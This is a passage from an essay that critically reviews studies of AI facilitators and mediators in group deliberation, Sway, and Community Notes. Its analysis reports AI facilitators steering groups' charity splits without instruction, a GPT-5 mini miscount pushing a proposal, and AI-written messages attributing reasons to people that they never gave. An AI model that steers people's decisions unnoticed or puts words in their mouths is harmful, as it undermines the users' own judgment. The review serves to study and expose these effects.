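When people explained why they liked a facilitator, many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues counted 90 such comments about the summarization facilitator and 106 about the principles one. But participation was no more equal than in unfacilitated rounds, and people sent slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

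That seems a little too strong. Participation was already fairly equal, since people sent about five messages each and typically differed from their group's average by only one or two. Message counts also don't measure whether others take up what a person says. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's point and others respond to it, that member gains influence without sending another message. But when people rated each round right after it, they didn't report feeling more heard in the facilitated ones. They described feeling more included only when they explained their preferences.

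Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where facilitators most influenced the outcome. This would be worrying, but they asked no survey questions about trust. The evidence is people's preference for facilitated rounds and the reasons they gave, so it is safer to conclude that people preferred the conditions in which steering occurred.

### Which charities gained and lost

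The clearest sign of steering involved the Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations. Its average share of the final splits was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than in unfacilitated rounds, and 3.8 points lower with the summarization facilitator. In the first study, groups with the Gemini facilitator gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than unfacilitated groups did. This is weaker evidence of steering because the unfacilitated groups must have come from the second study, which had different participants.

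Charities received an average of a third of the budget in each round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of that share. If all groups had carried equal weight, the two shifts together would have cost the women's fund roughly $65, compared with the $838 it received. That is a small amount, but the same percentage of a city's budget would be a substantial sum.

The evidence for these shifts is good but not conclusive. Parisi and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 comparisons, any of which could have shown a shift by chance. The drop for the women's fund had a p-value below 0.001, which would survive a correction for that many tests. However, the comparisons used only people's final splits and didn't adjust for their initial ones. Group members also tend to agree after a discussion, so the test overstated the evidence if it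 treated the three members as independent. Each comparison involved only about 75 groups per condition.

### How a facilitator with no aim can steer

No facilitator was instructed to favour a charity. Parisi and colleagues think the shifts arose mainly because facilitators repeated participants' proposals, including unusual ones, which made them look more legitimate. Repeating a figure can also pull later suggestions toward it. The shifts were larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation.

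The published transcripts contain plausible examples. One group in the first study was dividing money between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One person had suggested 40/40/20, and another had given the orphans nothing but was happy to change. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was any room for the orphans or whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare". The first person then offered to go up to 50/50. Gemini proposed 50/50/0, describing any money for the orphans as a "smaller symbolic percentage", and all three accepted. Perhaps they would have accepted 40/40/20 as readily if Gemini had proposed it. In another discussion, Haiku recommended a moderate split only after the lone dissenter had begun to give way, so the facilitator seems to have followed the group.

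A facilitator can also steer a group by asking questions. In one discussion that included the women's fund, all three people had privately put it first, giving it 60%, 45% and 40%. One of them then suggested splitting the money more equally while still prioritising women and the rainforest. The principles facilitator called this interesting and asked the others what they thought, which focused the discussion on a proposal likely to cut the fund's share. The others replied that women should be the top priority, and time ran out. This facilitator's most common diagnosis, made 636 times, was that a group had agreed too soon or without giving reasons. Questioning early agreement could weaken whichever charity starts out ahead. That might explain why the fund lost more under the principles facilitator than under the summarization facilitator, whereas we would expect the opposite if summaries were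 the main cause. This explanation is conjecture, and one transcript isn't enough to tell whether it's right.

A facilitator can also influence people by offering them options. GPT-5 mini opened one discussion with three sample splits, and a participant chose the second. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, recommend offering several options because a single recommendation can anchor people. That is sensible, but the facilitator still chooses which options to include.

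In the same discussion, a participant wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity. GPT-5 mini mistakenly counted it as 40 for the rainforest and 20 for aid to Sudan. It proposed giving the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%, when the correct averages were about 14% and 52%. Time ran out before anyone could accept the proposal. A facilitator can therefore push a group toward a charity without being biased in its favor, and people in a five-minute chat may not notice.

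The proposal a facilitator names first may matter too, but this is also conjecture because the experiment did not vary the order. Research on written summaries makes it plausible. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that, with every model tested except GPT-5, summaries of debates favoured people who spoke early or late over those in the middle. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also found that the order of opinions affected summaries. A facilitator with the same weakness might favour whoever spoke first.

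### Strangers with little to fight about

These were short conversations between strangers who had the same information, little reason for hostility and a reward for agreeing. None had spent years defending one charity over another, so the null result on consensus is weak evidence about whether a facilitator could help people with entrenched beliefs. The steering result might not generalize either, since people with firm views may be harder to influence than people choosing between good causes. Parisi and colleagues also used fast, lightly instructed models from 2025, and better facilitators might do more.

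Live facilitation has done better on a task where each person holds information the others need. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four shared facts and two that nobody else had. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. GPT-5, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 52 of 92 facilitated groups (57%) and 15 of 46 unfacilitated ones (33%).

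This is evidence about accuracy, which the charity task could not measure because it had no correct answer. But a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity more likely, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. When GPT-5 addressed the whole group, members shared more of the six private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7. Participation was no more equal, as in the charity experiment.

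Neither experiment included human facilitators. Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant difference between AI facilitators and ordinary participants given the same role. How AI compares with trained facilitators is still unknown. For a five-minute meeting, the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is usually no facilitator, but for a bitter local dispute it might well be a professional.

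### Seeking consensus or adding missing views

A facilitator could also give a group something new to discuss. Braley, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, tested Dynamic Deliberation on political discussions. Between rounds, an AI system writes possible consensus statements for participants to vote on, then suggests a focus for the next round to refine or extend emerging agreement. Participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. These effects were strongest among people with the most extreme initial views.

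That is more encouraging for entrenched disagreements than the charity experiment, since we might expect people with extreme views to reject a mediator. But a person can enjoy a more nuanced conversation without changing their mind, and Parisi and colleagues found that people preferred facilitators that did not measurably increase agreement. The statements could also be used to steer people. Enríquez and two colleagues, who all worked on Dynamic Deliberation, warn that AI-written consensus statements may replace people's own deliberation. They think it is safer for AI to find agreement among statements that people wrote themselves.

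As members of a group come to agree, they can also move further from everyone else. If four people who all lean against a policy discuss it, they may hear mostly arguments against it and end up closer together but more opposed. *Consensus or Diversity?*, a pilot study at Delft University of Technology by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two ways for an AI system to respond. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed offshore wind power and mandatory energy improvements for homes. Each student took part in one 15-minute discussion with each system.

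One system summarised common ground and suggested compromises. The other compared the discussion with profiles built from a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people, picked a kind of person whose view was missing, and used evidence to argue from that person's perspective. With the consensus-seeking system, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, including one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy. With the other system, most groups became more moderate, mainly because fewer people moved toward their group's initial position rather than because more moved against it.

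Only two of the four groups moved further in their initial direction, which is what we would expect by chance. The pilot also had no condition without AI, and Xia and colleagues call their results descriptive. It is useful mainly for showing how a consensus-seeking facilitator could worsen polarization even if it summarised everyone fairly.

The evidence that AI can widen a discussion is firmer. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered randomised experiments in which a bot looked for missing arguments and added them to a chat. This significantly increased the range of arguments, and telling people that the bot was an AI did not significantly change the effect. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a similar idea in *The Empty Chair*, with a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said the AI raised perspectives they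 had not considered, though some of its contributions were too general. Neither study shows that people with entrenched beliefs changed them.

Adding missing views also gives a system influence over the outcome, because it has to decide which views are missing. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might choose or portray absent people in a biased way. But this influence is easier to see than that of a summary. Their system showed the group a card describing each person it had added and why that perspective was absent, so participants could at least object to the choice.

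## Sway and guided reflection: helping people argue with each other

Sway is a chat platform meant to help university students reason better about subjects that many are afraid to discuss on campus, such as abortion and the Israel-Palestine conflict. Its developers, the philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella of Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*, a post on the blog Daily Nous. Unlike the charity experiment, which asked strangers to make a decision together, Sway doesn't ask for a decision or a shared statement. In the comments on the post, DiBella contrasts Sway with the Habermas Machine and says that Sway doesn't aim for consensus. But the main published evidence for Sway is that students' opinions become more moderate and move closer together.

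### How a conversation works

An instructor enters possible topics, and students mark how far they agree with a statement about each. Sway then tries to pair each student with someone who disagrees. If it has to pair two students with the same opinion, it picks one at random to play devil's advocate. Jones, in *Professor Dan Stone Encourages Healthy Disagreement at Bowdoin*, describes an economics course where students could chat live or reply in their own time, and where using real names was optional. Instructors can't read the chats, but they see a summary and each student's score on a short quiz about the discussion.

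An AI facilitator called Guide joins every chat. It can ask difficult questions, point out hidden assumptions and inconsistencies, and calm the conversation, but it may not give opinions or take sides. Students who disagree about a fact can also ask Guide, which draws on scholarly sources, according to Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*. (Heterodox Academy promotes open inquiry in universities and helped develop Sway.) Supplying facts gives Guide a way to make people's beliefs more accurate, which the Habermas Machine lacked. It also gives Guide more opportunity to steer people, because it has to choose which facts to mention.

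Sway also checks messages before students send them. It blocks slurs and personal attacks, and suggests a rewording when a message seems unconstructive. Attributing motives to the other person is one trigger, according to the Arthur Vining Davis Foundations' *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education*. Students can dismiss the suggestion, but then Guide steps in.

An invented exchange shows how these parts fit together. Tom strongly opposes admitting more immigrants, and Maya strongly favours it. Tom types that Maya only wants open borders because nobody is competing for her job. Sway suggests a different wording, that people with secure jobs may overlook what immigration costs other workers, and he accepts it. Maya replies that immigrants also create jobs. Guide asks Tom whether he would still object if wages didn't fall, and he says he would, because of housing. It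 then asks Maya whether she thinks every worker gains or only the average one, and she isn't sure. They ask Guide what economists have found about rents. Afterwards they take the quiz and rate the original statement again. Even if neither changes their rating, the conversation was useful because both now know that wages weren't Tom's main concern.

Some readers of the Daily Nous post objected that students need to learn to disagree face to face, and that people should do the facilitating. Cullen replied that the realistic alternative is usually a large class with no facilitated discussion. His own course on controversial ideas needed a teaching team of 16, and the assistants and graders cost about $40,000 in wages. He and DiBella expect skills learned on Sway to carry over to in-person conversations, but they had not tested this when they wrote the post.

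### What Sway's supporters report

Heterodox Academy's fact sheet *Sway* contains the largest set of results, based on more than 10,000 pairs of opinions recorded before and after chats on 1,630 topics at more than 80 institutions. Of the students who started at either end of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view. On polarizing issues such as abortion, immigration and gender, 51.5% did. The share of students holding extreme positions fell by 23% after one 30-minute conversation. Heterodox Academy also reports in its case study that partners' opinions ended up about 1.5 points closer on a seven-point scale, and that about 45% of students said they had changed their mind about something.

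These figures come from Sway's developers and an organisation that supports it. With so many students, chance is unlikely to explain them, but neither document reports a control group, so we don't know how much students' answers would have changed without Sway. Cullen and DiBella don't report a randomised test in their post either. *Now I Want to Listen More*, a conference paper on Sway in gender courses, describes more curiosity and humility among students, but the instructor combined Sway with other dialogue exercises.

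### Why extreme answers become more moderate on their own

People don't always answer the same question the same way. Someone who usually agrees may tick "strongly agree" after reading an upsetting news story, then go back to "agree" a week later. If we select people because their first answer was extreme, many of them will have been more extreme than usual that day, and their next answers will tend to be more moderate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

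Suppose 500 students take a survey twice and nobody's underlying view changes. A hundred of them have strong views and give an extreme answer 60% of the time. The other 400 have milder views and give an extreme answer 10% of the time.

| | Extreme answer in first survey | Extreme answer in both surveys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 students with strong views | 60 | 36 |
| 400 students with milder views | 40 | 4 |
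| Total | 100 | 40 |

Of the 100 students who first gave an extreme answer, 60 appear to have become more moderate. That is a higher proportion than the 56% reported for Sway, although nobody in this example had a conversation.

The fact sheet also reports that students were nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one. The example produces a similar ratio even though equal numbers of students move in each direction. Sixty of the 100 students who started with an extreme answer give a moderate one the second time, or 60%, and 60 of the 400 who started with a moderate answer give an extreme one, or 15%. Students appear four times as likely to moderate as to harden only because four times as many started with a moderate answer.

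The 23% fall in extreme positions is better evidence, because in the example the total number of extreme answers stays at 100. However, Sway pairs students because their first answers differ, and this selection can also produce a fall. Suppose all 100 students with extreme answers enter a discussion, but only 240 of the other 400 do. In the second survey, 40 of the 100 and 36 of the 240 give extreme answers. The number falls by 24%, from 100 to 76, even though nobody has changed their mind.

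Selection among students is probably weaker than that, since Cullen and DiBella say the vast majority get a partner who disagrees with them. But when an instructor offers several topics, matching students on one where they disagree will favour topics on which they happened to answer strongly. The 1.5-point figure has the same problem, because pairs chosen for being far apart will tend to be closer when measured again. Goyal and colleagues found that people converged after simply answering a survey twice.

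The conversations may well have moved opinions too. The developers could measure by how much if they asked a random half of the matched pairs to repeat the survey before they chat. They could measure what the AI adds by turning Guide off in some chats at random. This second comparison matters because discussion in the charity experiment brought people much closer together whether or not an AI facilitator was present.

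The rewordings probably have little direct effect. Sway flagged fewer than 0.4% of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, which is at most about a thousand messages among 11,000 students. Students might still write more politely because they know Sway checks their messages.

### Reflecting with a chatbot before the discussion

Google DeepMind ran a randomised experiment on a related idea, in which the AI helps people prepare and then leaves them to talk. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 1,173 people in the US who completed the study, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

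Before the ten-minute discussion, some participants spent seven minutes reflecting with a chatbot. Others spent the same time answering three questions in writing: what their view was, what they knew versus only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot covered the same topics but could respond to what people wrote, for example by asking them to explain step by step how a policy would work in practice. A control group watched an unrelated video.

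The chatbot had strict instructions to stay neutral. It could not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. It could raise a competing consideration, but not a series of objections, which might make people defensive. This is neutrality in the sense of equal treatment, which does not guarantee that the chatbot had no effect on people's conclusions. The experiment provides some evidence on whether it did.

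Li and colleagues measured the quality of each discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on features such as supporting a claim with reasons, taking counterarguments seriously and looking for a compromise. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 SD higher than those that had watched the video, which means that about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 SD higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did barely better than the video groups. The chatbot helped groups whose members disagreed (0.38 SD higher than the video groups) but made almost no difference when everyone was on the same side.

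The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the reflections and scored the discussions, so the scores might have favoured people who had picked up its way of reasoning. Human raters' scores for a sample of 108 messages mostly agreed with the model's on overall quality (a correlation of 0.70), but had almost no correlation with them on whether a message showed respect for the groups a policy affects.

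#### Did opinions converge?

Opinions converged during the discussion in all three conditions. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two group members furthest apart shrank by an average of 0.56 points in groups that had used the chatbot beforehand, 0.45 in those that had reflected in writing and 0.37 in those that had watched the video. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build deeper consensus. But they report only that each figure differs from zero, not whether the figures differ from each other, so the greater convergence in the chatbot groups could be due to chance.

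Regression to the mean is less of a worry here than with Sway. Li and colleagues chose the groups using people's initial ratings, but their baseline for measuring convergence was a second set of ratings, taken after the reflection. By then, any unusually extreme initial answers had had a chance to return to normal.

The second set of ratings also shows how unstable people's answers are. Among those who only watched the video, 17.4% changed their rating of the policy, compared with 30.1% of those who talked to the chatbot. More than half of the changes that followed the chatbot might therefore have happened anyway.

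People's opinions moved by about three-quarters of a point overall in every condition. Those who had used the chatbot moved more before the discussion and less during it. Li and colleagues take the equal overall movement as evidence that the chatbot did not steer people. They also found no difference in direction between the conditions, which their conclusion requires because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. On average, people in all three conditions turned slightly against facial recognition and work requirements.

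People who reflected alone by answering written questions ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (0.14 SD), perhaps because they had spent the time rehearsing their own arguments. Chatbot users reported more empathy for their opponents than the written group did, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than either other group. Most of these differences were small and disappeared after the discussion. The other groups may have caught up by talking to people who disagreed with them.

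### When the AI writes the messages

An earlier experiment tested rewordings like Sway's, using GPT-3, an early large language model. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, paired supporters and opponents of gun regulation in the US for online chats. In some pairs, GPT-3 occasionally offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The suggestions made messages more polite and showed that the writer had listened. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation more highly and expressed more respect for people on the other side, but opinions on gun policy did not systematically shift. The researchers were trying to improve the conversation, so this was a success by their standards, but it also shows that people can get on better without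 moving closer to agreement.

If conversations with opponents become more pleasant, people might have more of them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado tested this with 711 people in 80 online sessions (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, 2026). Groups of three or four discussed a political topic for four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each round. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested complete messages for them to send.

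One version of the assistant received only the user's position and instructions to reinforce it, even if the result was divisive. On immigration, it might suggest saying that "fear-driven narratives" distract from practical solutions. The other version also received the positions of the rest of the group and looked for common ground. It might suggest a message that put children's safety first but added that migrants can enrich a community.

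Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group. If two supporters of a policy are in one group and two opponents are in another, the score is 1. If each group has one supporter and one opponent, it is −1. With the group-aware assistant, the score fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, significantly more than without an assistant. The version that reinforced people's own positions made no significant difference to this score, although the average opinions of different groups moved further apart than without it.

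About a third of participants switched groups after each round, with or without an assistant, but when they had the group-aware assistant, their moves left the groups more mixed. Only 6.4% ever changed their stated position, so the fall in segregation came almost entirely from people moving between groups. Mixed groups could help people with entrenched beliefs, who can't hear the other side's reasons if they avoid everyone on that side. But twelve minutes of chat among strangers can't show whether mixed groups would last, or whether their members would eventually update their beliefs.

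Simply telling people to acknowledge others' points and find common ground did not reduce segregation, so Huq and colleagues conclude that the suggestions themselves helped. This comparison is weaker than the others because they did not randomly assign people between the main experiment and the sessions with instructions, which they ran months later, in 2026.

### Moderation, accuracy and meaning

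People can become more moderate without becoming more accurate. *Columbia tries using AI to cool off student tensions* (Field, 2025) reports that one of Sway's early studies had people discuss whether the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. If someone who is sure it was stolen and someone who is sure it wasn't both become more moderate, their views move closer together, but only the first person becomes more accurate.

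DiBella told Field that nearly half of students say they changed their mind about something, but that this isn't a measure of success in itself because they might have moved "in the direction of falsity". On topics that have a correct answer, Sway could report whether students moved towards it or away from it. Guide ought to help on those topics because it can supply evidence, but the published figures combine all topics.

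DiBella also says that students become less confident in their views and that he wants their opinions to be more malleable. Lower confidence could be valuable for people who have stopped updating, even if they don't immediately become more accurate, because it can make them open to evidence again. It is less valuable for someone who was right and had good reasons. On questions of value, such as much of the abortion debate, we would need a reason other than accuracy to think a moderate position is better than an extreme one.

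Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, where staff have been testing Sway, objects to treating dissent as a problem to be solved. His objection applies more to what a university might want from Sway than to its design, which lets students go on disagreeing. But the choice of topic matters a great deal, because pairing students implies that both positions deserve a hearing. Patrick Lin, commenting on the Daily Nous post, asked whether an AI could tell when a position doesn't deserve one, and suggested that a human should decide. Cullen replied that instructors already choose the topics.

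Rewording a message to make it politer may also change what the writer meant. In the invented exchange, Tom accused Maya of ignoring a cost she didn't have to bear. Sway's suggested version made a general claim about people with secure jobs. If Tom's point was about Maya's own motives, Sway replaced his argument with a different one. Cullen and DiBella intend the suggestions to preserve the core of the original, and students can refuse them. But refusing brings Guide into the conversation, which some students may prefer to avoid.

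The risk is greater when the AI writes the whole message. The assistants that Huq and colleagues tested had only a survey rating to indicate a participant's position, so they had to make up the reasons for it. Participants still sent 96% of the suggestions they used unedited, and these made up 37% of all messages with the group-aware assistant. Some people may have been responding to arguments and concessions that their opponents had never thought of. Researchers could check this by asking senders whether each message expressed their view, and recipients how strongly they thought the sender held it.

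## Community Notes and Polis: finding statements that opposing camps both accept

Another approach is to search for statements that opposing camps already accept, without trying to change people's opinions. Community Notes, on the social network X, does this with corrections to misleading posts, and Polis, an online consultation tool, does it with policy proposals. In both, people vote on short texts without talking to each other, and a text succeeds only if people who usually vote differently support it. People cast these votes themselves, whereas the Habermas Machine predicted most of its votes.

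### How Community Notes scores a correction

Volunteers write notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until the end of February 2022, X (then Twitter) published a note if a large enough share of its raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, put that share at 84%. A camp with enough raters could therefore get a note published on its own. The current method predicts every rating with the formula

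predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall average, a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's term, which is higher for people who rate notes generously.
- i_n is the note's term, or how helpful people find the note after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. This is the note's score.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, on a scale with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, so the model expects people to like notes from their own side.

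The system finds the viewpoint values that best predict the actual ratings, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar values. Nobody labels raters as left or right, but in practice the scale mostly matches left-right politics.

Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left camp (−1) | 100 of 100 find it helpful | 9 of 10 find it helpful |
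| Right camp (+1) | 0 of 10 find it helpful | 9 of 10 find it helpful |
| All raters | 91% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score (i_n) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The old rule would have published both notes. Under the new one, the model has to predict a rating of 1 for note A from the left camp and 0 from the right. Only a viewpoint of −0.5 and a score of 0.1 fit, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Another thousand helpful ratings from the left would change neither number, because the model already predicts that this camp will like the note. Both camps rate note B at 0.9 on average. A viewpoint term would make their predicted ratings differ, so the whole 0.5 difference from the baseline of 0.4 goes into the score.

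If nobody on the right had rated note A, the ratings alone couldn't show whether it was helpful or merely partisan. The method deals with this by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on a note's score as on its viewpoint. With many ratings from the left and none from the right, the best fit is again a viewpoint of about −0.5 and a score of about 0.1. A camp can therefore hold a note back as effectively by ignoring it as by voting against it.

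To appear on X, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several further checks. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) shows that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings no better than the baseline. With only 20 ratings, note B would score about 0.35. It would need 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40.

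### Polis and vTaiwan

In Polis, participants write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply, which leaves little room for arguing. The software maps participants so that those who voted alike are close together, then divides them into a few groups. To find common ground, it estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies these chances.

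In a consultation with 900 people in one group and 100 in the other, a statement with 90% support in the large group and 20% in the small one would have 83% support overall but score only 0.18. A statement with 70% support in both groups would score 0.49. Unlike Community Notes, Polis works out the groups afresh from the votes on each issue, so it doesn't assume people always divide in the same way.

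The best-known example is vTaiwan, a consultation process set up by a government minister and volunteers from the civic technology community g0v. It began after student protesters occupied Taiwan's legislature in 2014, and in 2015 it took up the dispute over Uber. Participants split into one group that favoured Uber and another that favoured taxis, but both supported statements on issues such as insurance, safety and fair competition. The government drew on these statements to write rules that allowed ride-hailing apps to operate with licensed drivers. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed rental companies.

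By 2018 organisers had used vTaiwan for 26 issues, and by their count the government had acted on about 80% of them. But ministries never had to use it or follow its results, and official use dwindled. The government's own participation platform, Join, became the main channel, while volunteers kept vTaiwan going. The Uber consultation could succeed without anyone changing their mind, because Polis looks for agreement that people already have. Polis can therefore help entrenched groups make a practical decision, but only where they already share a position.

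### What published notes achieve

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of notes on that topic entirely accurate. Notes can also help readers, whatever their politics, recognise that a post is misleading, according to an experiment described in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025).

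Published notes also slow a post's spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared. A visible note cut reposts by an average of 62% over the next 12 hours.

However, the median note appeared 18 hours after the post, and half of a typical post's reposts came within about six hours. Laprevotte cites estimates that roughly 80% of engagement happens before a note appears. A 62% cut to the remaining 20% would reduce the total by only about 12%.

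Some evidence suggests that the raters themselves also converged. Bertani and colleagues compared 4,367 contributors before and after X abandoned the majority rule. The contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among those active in both periods. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but they matched the division between camps less closely.

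The study had no control group, so other changes at X might explain the result. People may also have learned to rate notes strategically. New contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus, which gives them a reason to predict that consensus instead of saying what they think.

### The notes that never appear

X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes. Some of the rest are held back by disagreement between camps, but many just lack raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed the other main checks but scored below the required 0.40. About a third would reach that score if they received more ratings like the ones they already had.

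Laprevotte also tested a rule that publishes a note if each side supports it more strongly than it supported notes X had already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the ones X published. A separate sample of raters graded the added notes about as highly as the notes that only X's rule selected.

Disagreement probably matters more on divisive topics. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, calculated how often notes on different topics were published.

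| Topic | Notes published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

These rates don't measure how many useful notes the rule blocks, because people may also write worse notes on divisive topics. To find out, independent experts would need to check a large sample of unpublished notes.

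Andreou and Sirivianos also refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint scales instead of one. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second scale, but only 11.7% of the most divisive.

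A note that cites a health agency might therefore persuade trusting people in both parties and still fail because distrustful people in both reject it. Ann's distrust of her source, in the first example of Bayesian updating, would have the same effect. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish such notes, some of which may simply be less helpful.

The rule can fail even on a plain matter of fact. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post received 4.6 million views. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, dozens of people wrote corrections, but no correction reached consensus. DiResta (2026) adds in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that state officials, law enforcement and the Associated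 Press had disputed the allegations of rigging.

The problem may be widespread. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the ratings company NewsGuard found no visible correction for 93.1% of the false midterm claims it examined. But some of those posts may never have had a good note.

### What a missing note means

Approval from both camps is good evidence of accuracy if the camps tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each camp independently approves 80% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. Both will approve 64% of the accurate notes and 4% of the inaccurate ones, so an accurate note is 16 times as likely as an inaccurate one to be approved by both.

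Now suppose that, on one topic, the second camp rejects nearly everything, approving 10% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones. Both camps then approve 8% of accurate notes and 1% of inaccurate ones. Joint approval still has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the few published notes deserve some trust. But 92% of accurate notes and 99% of inaccurate ones go unpublished. The absence of a note therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.93, which makes it almost useless as evidence of whether the proposed correction was accurate.

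These figures are invented, and real camps can share a mistake, which could let a false note pass easily. Still, I think the asymmetry is the best way to understand the rule.

Readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false headlines seem more accurate. Approval from both camps works fairly well as a test on scams, where both want the truth, but on a disputed election it can let the camp that rejects a true claim block the correction.

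### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI systems to write notes, although human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, explain that a new system must first pass automated checks on 50 draft notes. The checks test whether each note's links work, whether the note is abusive, and whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinions. The system can then submit a limited number of notes a day, and the limit rises if raters approve of its notes.

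X runs the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. Versions of the language model Grok research a post and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject. The system also deletes submitted notes if their early ratings are poor. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that raters judged helpful, though its notes received only 22% of ratings. The daily number of helpful notes from all writers has grown by 86% since AI systems joined.

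DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that X ran the accounts behind most published notes, which had not previously been clear. Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Raters can still block a note, but X's models now determine much of what they vote on.

The Community Writer also skips posts that seem unlikely to get a published note. In its largest feed, only 17% of posts pass this filter. Filtering reduces the feed's coverage of posts on which a human-written note succeeded from 73% to 56%. The filter saves raters' time, but it probably also steers the system away from disputes in which one camp rejects a true correction. If so, an increase in published notes would not show progress on those disputes.

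Independent researchers Li and Bakker (2026) also tested an AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, submitting 1,614 AI-written notes to X and comparing them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. After adjusting for differences between raters, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

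X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI's notes (13% against 18%), probably in part because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher. The study measured approval and did not have experts check the notes' accuracy.

AI can also combine the notes people have already proposed on a post into a "Supernote". A language model writes many versions, and a second model, trained on past ratings, picks the one that a varied group of raters is most likely to find helpful. In a 2025 experiment on 100 posts, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note about three-quarters of the time. Miller and colleagues point out that these participants were recruited for the test and were not raters on X. Merging notes could help when each contains part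 of the answer, but better wording won't satisfy a camp that rejects the fact.

### What outsiders can check

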